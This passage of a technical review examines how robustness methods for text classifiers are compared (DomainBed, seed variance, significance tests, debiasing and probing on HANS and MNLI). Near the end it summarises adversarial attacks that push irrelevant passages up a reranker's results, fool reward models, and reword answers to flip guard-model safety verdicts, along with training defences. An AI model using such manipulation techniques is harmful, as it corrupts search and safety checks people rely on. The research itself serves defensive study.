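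For models that developers still fine-tune, ID performance seems to remain a useful guide to OOD performance in at least one other field. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) applied Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which settings to try next, to the fine-tuning of models with seven or eight billion weights. It measured the lead of the chosen settings over the alternative on ordinary mathematics problems and on four harder competition sets. A clear lead on the ordinary problems generally appeared on the competition sets too, and when the ID difference was within a point, the OOD difference usually was as well. This resembles the trend in GLUE-X, but the study concerns mathematics and does not test a robustness method.

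None of these newer studies repeats the BOSS comparison with current models, so they cannot replace its figures. A useful repeat would test the prompted and fine-tuned models on tweets and reviews written after both models' training data was collected. It would also test a large model before and after fine-tuning, as Yuan and colleagues did with T5-3B. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell whether a prompted model does better because its weights stayed unchanged or because it was a much stronger model from the start.

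## Whether the comparisons are fair to either side

Supporters of robustness methods cite published gains, and critics cite benchmarks on which those gains disappear. Both kinds of result depend on how researchers chose the settings, how many times they repeated training and how many test examples they had. Without that information, most differences of one or two points are too small to interpret, whichever side they favour. Some effects are much larger, but averaging over many datasets can hide them.

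### Choosing settings without the target data

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the size of FreeLB's perturbations. Developers usually try several values and keep the model that is most accurate on validation examples held back from the training source. A researcher with a benchmark could instead keep the model that does best on the OOD examples, which is often a different model.

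In Tu and colleagues' experiment with BERT-base, a researcher would stop training after about three passes through the data if selecting on MNLI, and after about ten if selecting on HANS. If a researcher selects on out-of-distribution data for a new method but on in-distribution data for the baseline, the new method will seem to help even if it does nothing.

A developer who has only product reviews must choose between models using in-distribution data. Labelling 200 tweets would reveal only a very large difference between two models, because with accuracy near 50% the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. The developer could also train on those tweets, but then the problem would no longer be single-source generalization.

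Some of the published evidence relies on settings chosen on OOD data, including Clark and colleagues' scores for the ensemble with a penalty. Kumar and colleagues' result for linear probing on images is more convincing, because plain fine-tuning did worse even when its settings were chosen on OOD data.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for domain-generalization methods in image classification. Earlier papers had used different networks, data and model-selection rules, so their results were hard to compare. DomainBed compares plain training with eight other methods, including group DRO and IRM, on seven datasets. Each dataset has several labelled domains, such as photographs and cartoons. DomainBed trains each model on all but one domain and tests it on the one left out.

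For every method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings and compared three ways of choosing among them:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from all the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the left-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains.
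- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, but it shows how much better selection might achieve.

The whole study was repeated three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets and separate results for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

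| Selection rule | Plain training, average | Best other method, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Plain training also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve other methods too. But when they gave every method the same network and tuning, none was clearly better, which suggests that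 weak baselines had inflated some of the earlier gains.

With oracle selection, IRM beat plain training by only 0.3 points on average across seven datasets, but by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, which has the kind of shift IRM was designed for. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points worse on average. Its advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared with training-domain validation, which tends to select models that rely on colour because they can do well on held-out images from the training domains.

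*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), which proposes another method and its own procedure for selecting settings, argues that DomainBed may understate what many methods can do. Validation data, it argues, mislead the selection because they contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The Colored MNIST results support this explanation. They do not make DomainBed unfair to developers, however, because a developer cannot benefit from a good setting without being able to identify it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already argued that a domain-generalization method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

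The selection problem also arises with text. MNLI's validation pairs come from the same source as its training pairs and contain the same word-overlap shortcut, so a model that uses the shortcut loses little accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out validation is possible if the training data have suitable labels. For example, a developer could train on 28 of the 29 Amazon product categories and validate on the other. But a new product category is much more like the training data than a tweet is, so settings that work well on a new category may not work well on tweets.

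DomainBed's numbers do not apply directly to text. They come from image classifiers trained on several labelled domains, while the developer with product reviews has a single source. DomainBed's "plain" training also included cropping, flipping and changing the colours of most images, which would count as a robustness method in the comparisons on text. DomainBed therefore shows that the other methods added little to training with augmentation, not that augmentation is useless. Its image edits also rarely change what an image shows, whereas EDA's edits can reverse an NLI label.

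### Repeating the same training run

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base model on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
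| HANS, non-entailment pairs with the same words in any order | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Of these, pairs with subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |

All 100 models scored about equally well on MNLI, but some got every swapped pair wrong and others got most right. Accuracy varied much less on the other five main categories of HANS. Running the same code twice could therefore change accuracy on the swapped pairs by tens of points.

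*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models. The models that did relatively well on these overlap pairs and those that failed badly lay in separate low-loss regions, or "basins", of the space of possible weights. The random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, may therefore determine which of two quite different solutions a model learns. A score averaged over seeds can then fail to describe either kind of model.

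The overall HANS score varies less because the unstable category is one of six equal parts. Based on the category figures, the overall score should have a standard deviation of about 2 points if the categories vary independently, and about 3 if they rise and fall together. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points. If the debiasing gains of 5.5 and 8.1 points came from one run of each method, the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference would fall to between 1.3 and 2.1 points, and a gain of 8 points would be strong evidence.

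Two training runs with the same accuracy on all possible examples will still get different examples wrong, so one will usually score higher on a finite test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separates this luck from real differences in quality by calculating how much scores would vary if the errors were independent and attributing the excess variation to real differences.

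Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. BERT-base's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, the observed standard deviation was 2.24 points and the real one 2.08. Rerunning BERT-large and keeping the model with the best validation score can therefore produce a better model, while doing the same with BERT-base mostly selects runs that scored well by chance.

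Real differences between runs also seem to grow under distribution shift. When Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, the real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 on a set of sketches. These results are for images, but they are consistent with the contrast between MNLI and HANS. Even when several runs agree on ID data, a single OOD score may not be typical.

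Yuan and colleagues repeated training five times for each sample size when they plotted in-distribution against out-of-distribution performance, but they do not state how many runs each score in their comparison of robustness methods is based on. This weakens any conclusion drawn from one row of a benchmark table.

### Sampling error in the BOSS scores

Even if training always produced the same model, a different sample of test examples would give a different score. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ examples, and their scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

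$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time. The table applies the formula to three of FreeLB's results on BOSS.

| Test set | Examples | Plain | FreeLB | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil | 823 | 57.47 | 63.55 | +6.08 | 2.41 | 2.5 | +1.4 to +10.8 |
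| SST | 1,067 | 75.16 | 76.66 | +1.50 | 1.85 | 0.8 | −2.1 to +5.1 |
| SemEval | 20,622 | 49.90 | 47.88 | −2.02 | 0.49 | 4.1 | −3.0 to −1.1 |

The gain on SST is 16 sentences and could easily be due to chance. The loss on SemEval is only slightly larger but much harder to attribute to chance, because the test set has about 20 times as many examples. Yuan and colleagues say they balanced the classes in SemEval by discarding examples, so they may have tested on fewer tweets than they list. With half as many tweets, the loss would still be 2.9 standard errors.

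FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil is 2.5 standard errors from zero, but it is the largest of FreeLB's 15 OOD differences. If FreeLB made no difference anywhere, at least one of 15 independent tests would still give a result this far from zero about 16% of the time. Without a prior reason to expect a gain on AdvCivil, the result is weaker evidence than it would be if AdvCivil were the only test.

FreeLB's mean gain over the nine OOD sets scored by accuracy is 0.87 points. The same calculation gives this mean a standard error of 0.50 and a 95% interval from −0.1 to +1.8. If training runs also varied by 2 points on each set, the interval would widen to between −1.2 and +3.0. The BOSS results therefore don't show whether FreeLB has a small benefit or none, but they make an average gain of 5 points on these sets very unlikely. Describing this result as "no improvement" rather than "no significant improvement"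 would claim too much.

Treating the two scores as independent is usually too cautious, because both models answer the same questions. A paired test uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If FreeLB alone is right on $c$ examples and plain fine-tuning alone is right on $b$, McNemar's test compares

$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

with the usual threshold of about 2. On SST, $c-b$ is 16, but the published scores do not reveal $b+c$. These are three possibilities:

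| Only FreeLB right | Only plain fine-tuning right | Total | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 187 | 390 | 0.8 |
| 58 | 42 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 35 | 19 | 54 | 2.2 |

The first row assumes independence, but two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights normally agree much more often than that would imply. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, pairs of BERT models gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI examples on average. The SST gain and the SemEval loss could therefore both be stronger evidence than the first calculation suggests. Researchers can settle this by publishing each model's answers instead of only its score.

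A paired test still compares two trained models, not two training methods. The SemEval result is good evidence that this FreeLB model is worse on tweets than this plain model, but another seed might reverse the order. To compare the methods, researchers need several runs of each and should estimate uncertainty from the variation between runs as well as between test examples.

### Equal tuning budgets

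Trying more settings for one method than for another can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose all settings of both methods are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of three scores will be about 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above it. A researcher who tries three settings for plain fine-tuning and 20 for a new method, then reports the best test score of each, will on average find a gain of about 1 point, and many published gains are no larger than that.

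The remedy is to choose settings on one set of examples and report accuracy on another. Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026) did this in *AutoTail-BSFGM* with a "lockbox" set, which they used only after fixing their method's settings. Their method combines adversarial perturbation of the embeddings with two changes to the loss that help rare classes. They compared it with label smoothing on Chinese scholarly texts, using the same pretrained models, learning rate, number of training passes and three seeds for both.

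| Task and pretrained model | Gain on validation data | Gain on lockbox data |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts into 67 disciplines, Chinese RoBERTa | +1.42 | +0.49 |
| Abstracts into 67 disciplines, MacBERT | +0.83 | +0.49 |
| Titles into 13 categories, MacBERT | +0.70 | −0.08 |

All three gains were smaller on the lockbox data, as expected if choosing settings on the validation data had inflated them. Chance could also explain part of the drop, because the lockbox sets have only 960 abstracts and 800 titles. For abstracts with MacBERT, a paired McNemar test gave a *p*-value of 0.023 on validation data and 0.275 on lockbox data. Even the 0.023 overstates the evidence, because Xiang and colleagues pooled the answers from three seeds, and the test treats the three results for each abstract as independent.

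All the splits come from the same collection, so this experiment does not test OOD robustness. It matched the training settings but not the compute, as the new method took 1.6 to 2 times as long to train. Plain fine-tuning could have used the extra time for more passes or more trials.

There is no single fair way to match budgets. FreeLB with three perturbation steps needs roughly three times as much computation per batch as plain fine-tuning, so it gets more compute if both methods run the same number of trials and fewer trials if both get the same compute. Equal trials also put methods with more settings at a disadvantage, because 20 random trials cover their possible combinations less thoroughly. Equal compute is the more relevant comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. A researcher who wants to know what each method can achieve might increase the number of trials until the scores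 stop improving.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which compares image models, also tuned each algorithm separately, using a grid search and stopping training when validation accuracy no longer improved. For text, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides a common set of tools for studying provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize one hospital's writing style because most positive training cases came from there, and then fail when the proportions change. Shared software makes comparisons easier to repeat, but researchers still have to ensure that they are fair to each method.

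The comparison in BOSS may be unfair to the robustness methods. Yuan and colleagues report no tuning budget for the five they tested, so poor settings may have lowered some of their scores. The methods also date from 2015 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about later ones such as SALAD. However, much of the evidence for newer methods comes from their inventors, who have more reason to tune the new method than the baseline.

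A fair average can also be the wrong measure for a particular user. On the title task, Xiang and colleagues grouped the categories by how common they were in the training data. On validation data, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for the rarest categories and fell by 1.6 for the middle group, while overall accuracy rose by 0.7. Someone who needs to find papers in small fields might value that gain even if overall accuracy stayed the same. But results for small groups are less certain. On the lockbox data, the rarest categories gained 2.1 points, or four more correct answers out of 189, counting each title once for each of the three seeds.

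## Why a gain on one shift often fails to carry over to another

Even in a fair comparison, a method can help on one test set and hurt on another. After training on Amazon reviews, FreeLB did better than plain fine-tuning on film-review sentences and worse on tweets. Chance explains some of this unevenness. Another explanation is that each method prepares a model for one kind of change, while the test data may have changed in a different way. This is largely right, but it leaves out shortcuts that a model also needs to find the correct answer.

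### The mismatch argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every robustness method assumes something about how future text will differ from the training text.
2. The test sets in a suite such as BOSS differ from the training set in different ways.
3. Therefore, no single method should gain on all of them.

The assumptions are easy to identify for most of the methods in BOSS, and plain fine-tuning has one too.

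| Method | What it assumes | Where that does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | The features that predict best in training will keep doing so | A shortcut stops working |
| EDA | Small word edits leave the label unchanged | The label depends on word order or on a single word |
| FreeLB | Texts with slightly different embeddings have the same label | The new text is very unlike the training text |
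| Debiasing ensemble | The weak model relies on the cues that will fail | Those cues still work, but the topic is new |
| Focal loss | Hard training examples teach what future text requires | The hard examples are mislabelled |

Group DRO depends on the groups in the training data still being the important ones at test time, and counterfactual editing depends on the editors changing every feature that matters. Label smoothing fits this explanation less well, because it limits a model's confidence without favouring any feature over another.

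Test sets differ in what they change, even when they target the same shortcut. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned two models on MNLI and measured their reliance on word overlap both on HANS and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI overlap pairs, entailment | MNLI overlap pairs, no entailment |
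|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa-large appears to rely very little on word overlap, but it gets nearly half of the non-entailment pairs in HANS wrong. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives, or adverbs like "probably" that weaken a statement. So a low score on HANS can mean that a model relies on word overlap, that it has not learned the grammar, or both.

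Štefánik and colleagues found that popular OOD tests for SQuAD models contain the same kinds of shortcut as SQuAD, so a method that stops a model from relying on those shortcuts could lower its accuracy on all of these tests.

The argument gives a good reason to expect uneven gains, but losses would follow only if preparing a model for one shift made it worse at handling another. A method could also help where its assumption holds and make no difference elsewhere, or it could improve the model in general. T5-3B improved on nine of the 12 BOSS sets in the earlier comparison, although a larger model is not designed for any particular shift. Confidence regularization improved accuracy on HANS without lowering it on MNLI.

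### A shortcut that still works on a new topic

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to separate positive from negative reviews, which are equally common, and trains on product reviews. Unhappy customers tend to write more, so a classifier can use review length as a shortcut. One classifier uses only length, while a second uses the intended feature, words of praise or complaint such as "sturdy" and "leaks".

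| Test data | Accuracy using length | Accuracy using praise and complaints | Effect of removing the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews like the training data | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Product reviews from a site where all reviews have the same length | 50% | 85% | +35 |
| Film reviews | 80% | 60% | −20 |

On the site where reviews have a fixed length, the length shortcut is no better than chance. It still mostly works on film reviews, because disappointed viewers also write at length. The second classifier, which relies on the intended feature, does badly on film reviews because its training data didn't include words such as "gripping" or "overacted".

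A perfect debiasing method would turn the first classifier into the second. Average OOD accuracy would then rise from 65% to 72.5% on a benchmark with one test set of each kind, but fall from 70% to 68.3% on a benchmark with one fixed-length set and two sets of film reviews. By choosing the mix of test sets, the benchmark's designers therefore determine, perhaps without meaning to, whether the method appears to work.

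The same calculation applies to a developer's own data. If a share $q$ of the unfamiliar text breaks the shortcut and the rest changes the topic, the two classifiers are equally accurate when

$$50q + 80(1-q) = 85q + 60(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 4/11$, so removing the shortcut pays only if it fails in more than about 36% of the unfamiliar text.

If the second classifier had learned the vocabulary of film reviews during pretraining, it might score 85% there too, and removing the shortcut would help on both kinds of new text. How well a debiasing method works therefore depends partly on how good the model's other features are.

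### What one training set can reveal

A more basic objection applies to any method that uses only the training data. The developer in the example has the same product reviews whether the next batch of text comes from the fixed-length site or from a film magazine, so such a method will produce the same classifier in both cases, even though the best classifier is different in each.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares two precise definitions of a spurious correlation. Under the first, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A program can check for this in the training data, but in reviews the definition would reject "excellent" as well as "Spielberg". Under the second, a correlation is spurious if the feature has no direct causal link to the label. This definition separates the two words correctly, but applying it requires knowledge about reviews that the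 correlations alone do not provide.

Experiments on NLI support the objection. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI had almost identical accuracy there but very different accuracy on some HANS pairs, so training on MNLI evidently did not determine which of several solutions a model learned. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) also compares MNLI-trained models that do well on the overlap pairs in HANS with others that follow the shortcut.

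However, training data usually contain some evidence against a shortcut. In the example, length and vocabulary predict different labels for 22% of the training reviews if their errors are independent. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models can learn a lot from far fewer counterexamples.

But counterexamples show only that a feature is imperfect in the current data. Length is right in 61% of the disagreements, so plain fine-tuning still tends to favor it. The developer needs outside information, such as from pretraining, a second dataset or knowledge of the target site, to conclude that length will fail after a shift. The objection therefore supports the mismatch argument. Without that information, a method must rely on an assumption about which features will stay predictive, and any such assumption will suit some shifts better than others.

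### Shortcuts that the correct answer needs

So far, the shortcut has been something a model can do without. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the best-known shortcuts in language tasks are different, because a model must use them to find the correct label. They describe a feature $f$ and a label $y$ by two probabilities:

$$PN = P\big(\text{the label would change without } f \mid f \text{ is present and the label is } y\big)$$

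$$PS = P\big(\text{the label would become } y \text{ with } f \mid f \text{ is absent and the label is not } y\big)$$

*PN* is the probability of necessity and *PS* is the probability of sufficiency. Suppose that replacing "not" with another suitable word changes the label of 80 out of 100 contradictions, and that adding "not" turns 30 out of 100 other pairs into contradictions. Then "not" has a *PN* of 0.8 and a *PS* of 0.3. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - PS$, which is 0.7 here.

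A director's name in a film review scores low on both measures, so a model should ignore it. But a model needs negation in NLI, since the word "not" is all that makes "The lid will not crack" contradict "The lid will crack". The mistake would be to rely on negation without checking what it negates. Word overlap is also necessary in this sense, because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually changes the label.

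Joshi and colleagues built an artificial task that makes the difference clear. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers are identical or the number 2 occurs in the sequence, but not both. If the four combinations are equally common, the labels are as follows:

| First two numbers identical | 2 occurs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
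| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0 |

The presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label here, since half of the sequences with a 2 have label 1. But a model that ignores it can do no better than chance, so balancing the data removes the correlation without making the feature irrelevant.

They found a similar problem in MNLI. They divided the training pairs into two groups, one with high word overlap and one with low, and discarded examples until the three labels were equally common within each group. Then they trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks that they had added to some hypotheses.

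Models trained on pairs with exclamation marks did about equally well on pairs without them, and vice versa. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training. The two groups require different knowledge. "It rained the whole week" entails "It rained the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while inferring "Her winters are cold" from "She lives in the far north of Norway" requires knowing about the climate.

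Even if a method removes the correlation completely, transfer may still fail because the model has learned how the feature combines with the rest of the sentence only in familiar cases. Training on one group is an extreme test, since real datasets mix high and low overlap. But a developer who uses sentences of one type to correct a model's reliance on overlap should not expect it to handle other types. Consistent with this, McCoy and colleagues' BERT model failed on a type of passive that they had left out of the added data.

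Deleting such a feature can directly reduce accuracy. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly found and removed directions in the model's internal representation that revealed the feature. After about 300 rounds, a simple classifier could no longer detect word overlap well, and accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the ones that debiasing should help. Removing the exclamation marks from the representation had little effect on accuracy.

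### Debiased models still encode the shortcut

A debiasing method might change a model's answers without removing the shortcut from its internal representation. The model could then rely on the shortcut again under another shift. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used probes to test whether the shortcut remains in the representation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a sentence pair, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, using only the main model's representation of the pair.

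The reported score is how far the probe compresses these yes-or-no answers. A compression of 4 means that transmitting the answers takes a quarter as many bits with the representations as with random guessing. Higher values mean the property is easier to extract.

The table gives some of the results for BERT-base on MNLI, averaged over five training runs. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $(1-b)^\gamma$, where $b$ is the probability a weak model assigns to the correct label. The HANS columns cover only pairs without entailment.

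| Training method | Compression, overlap in any order | HANS, any order | Compression, unbroken stretch | HANS, unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as weak model | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

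Every debiasing method improved accuracy on HANS but also made word overlap easier to extract. Increasing $\gamma$, which strengthens the debiasing, made it easier still. The accuracy gains also depended heavily on the type of pair. The product of experts gained 26 points when the shared words could come in any order but only 11 when they formed an unbroken stretch of the premise.

Mendelson and Belinkov also calculated seven correlations, for various shortcuts and datasets, between a method's gain on a challenge set and how extractable the shortcut was. Six were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are very uncertain. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the any-order HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0% while compression fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.2. A model can therefore improve on HANS without encoding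 overlap more strongly.

Joshi and colleagues have a less worrying explanation for these results. To handle "not good" correctly, a model has to represent "not", so a probe will find it there. If this is right, debiasing should leave a necessary feature easy to extract and make an irrelevant one harder to extract. They checked this with RoBERTa-large:

| Training method | Compression, word overlap | Compression, exclamation marks |
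|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The results for data balancing fit the prediction well. The other two methods hardly changed how easily the probe could detect the exclamation marks, and one of them made it slightly easier. The explanation is convincing for overlap, but these results do not show that debiasing generally removes irrelevant features.

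More recent work suggests that debiasing need not strengthen the encoding of shortcuts. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its own method, DCT, made several shortcuts harder to extract, while the other debiasing methods it tested made them easier to extract. But making a feature harder to extract is not necessarily better. When Joshi and colleagues removed overlap from the representation, accuracy fell, so a probe alone cannot show whether a model uses a feature well or badly.

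### How much a HANS score says about other tests

Some of the largest debiasing gains have been on HANS, so it matters whether they extend to other data. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained on MNLI and used HANS as their only separate test. Their scores show how much HANS results depend on the details of training, but not how a model that improves on HANS performs on other data.

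The debiasing method HEX removes from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model can also express. It scored 50.6% on HANS, which is chance level, and only 56.3% on MNLI, where plain fine-tuning scored 83.7%. In this single run, HEX removed much of what the model needed for the task itself. Product of experts and confidence regularization, which use a weak model during training, did much better in other experiments, so HEX's poor result is not evidence against debiasing in general.

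The plain fine-tuning scores are more troubling because they differ so much between training programs. BERT-base averaged 54.0% on HANS over three runs with a widely used program and 69% over 16 runs with Bhargava and colleagues' own program, though its accuracy on MNLI was about 84% both times. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores and that implementation details can matter a great deal. The 15-point difference is larger than the gains that Clark and colleagues and Utama and colleagues obtained with a product of experts, so a gain over the weaker baseline might shrink or disappear against the stronger one.

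A model can also score well on HANS and still favor entailment. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and added, replaced, swapped or deleted characters in 30% of the content words. These typos reduce the exact overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model that relied on overlap should predict entailment less often. Instead, for both models and all four kinds of typo, accuracy rose on entailment pairs and fell on contradictions. With added characters, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions.

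Bhargava and colleagues think the models relied on whatever overlap remained when they could not recognize anything more specific. Alternatively, the typos may have destroyed the evidence for contradiction. Either way, the models were biased towards entailment on difficult text, even though these training procedures had given fairly good average scores on HANS.

*Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) warns that a method aimed at one shortcut may introduce another bias and reduce overall robustness. Its method augments each training sentence with a simple description of who does what to whom. The paper also reports that models can be vulnerable to the overlap shortcut even when the training data do not contain it, in which case cleaning the data would not be enough.

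Tests of whether HANS gains carry over give mixed results. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, all the debiasing methods improved performance on HANS, but some debiased models did no better than plain fine-tuning on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The HANS and MNLI comparisons used partly different weak models, so they are only indirect evidence that gains fail to carry over. McCoy and colleagues found that the gain from training on HANS-like examples did extend to sentences with comparatives, but that test also concerned word overlap, not a different kind of shift.

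### Why word edits suit some tasks better than others

The task also affects whether a method's assumption holds. In sentiment analysis, a label often stays correct after small changes to the words, because it describes the whole text and several words usually indicate it. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, each enough to show that it is positive. If EDA deletes each word with a probability of 0.1, it will remove all three in about one copy out of 1,000.

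Editing words is more likely to make a label wrong in NLI, because a single word can change how two texts relate. In the earlier example of the nurse and the doctor, three of EDA's four edits made "entailment" the wrong label.

Named entity recognition labels every word, so editing sentences to augment the training data can damage the labels. In "Maria Berg flew to Oslo", the first two words are a person's name and the last is a location. Inserting a word after "Maria" splits the name. Swapping "Maria" and "Oslo" produces "Oslo Berg flew to Maria". If the labels stay in their old positions, "Oslo" is labeled as part of a person's name. If they move with the words, the model learns from an example in which a person flies to another person. Synonym replacement is little help with names either, since it could replace the company name "Apple" with a word for a fruit.

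In SQuAD-style question answering, the label is the position of the answer in a passage. Suppose the passage is "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and the question asks when the bridge opened. Inserting a word before "1932" shifts the answer by one word. A program can correct the position, but if an edit deletes "1932", the passage no longer answers the question.

FreeLB avoids these problems because it leaves every word in place, so Yuan and colleagues could use it on all five BOSS tasks. But an edit that preserves the label may not help. In BOSS, EDA lowered average OOD accuracy even on sentiment, perhaps because moving or deleting words in product reviews does little to prepare a model for tweets.

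### Recent tests of transfer

Three newer studies measured whether training for one shift helps with another. None covers the BOSS tasks, but their results show how far a gain can carry over, depending on how closely the training examples resemble the test examples.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts, including a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. An attacker could edit an irrelevant passage step by step until it ranked first, insert the search query into an irrelevant passage, or insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage to raise its score. The table gives the average number of steps an attacker needed for three kinds of edit, counting failed attacks as 512, and the success rate of the two kinds of insertion.

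| Training method | Simple edits, steps | Gradient-guided swaps, steps | Language-model swaps, steps | Inserted sentence, success | Inserted query, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
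| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on simple edits, such as swapped characters or deleted words, more than doubled the number of steps that attacks of that kind needed. It also helped against swaps proposed by a language model, which none of the training methods had included, but it gave no protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text made insertion attacks fail almost every time but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Perturbing the embeddings, as FreeLB does, helped modestly against edits and made little difference against insertions.

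The training examples were very close to the tests, since most contained a one-step version of an attack that Tamber and colleagues later ran for up to 512 steps. Even so, the protection seldom extended from edits to insertions or the reverse, as expected from the mismatch argument. One notable exception was a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. Training it on inserted text raised the number of simple edits an attack needed from 98 to 163. Combining the methods gave broad protection because the training then included every main kind of attack.

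Models can also become less robust under a shift while keeping roughly the same ranking. Kumar and Mishra describe OODRobustBench, which tests adversarially robust models when the data or the type of attack changes. The models' robustness falls considerably, but those that are most robust on familiar data also tend to be the most robust on new data.

Paraphrasing gave a more favourable result. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, worked with six guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Rewording an answer often changed the verdict. They therefore used a language model to paraphrase answers and trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer nearly the same score. If $p_i$ is the score of version $i$ and $\hat p$ a common target, the loss is

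$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

They then tested the models on styles absent from the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. They measured the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. The averages below weight the six models equally.

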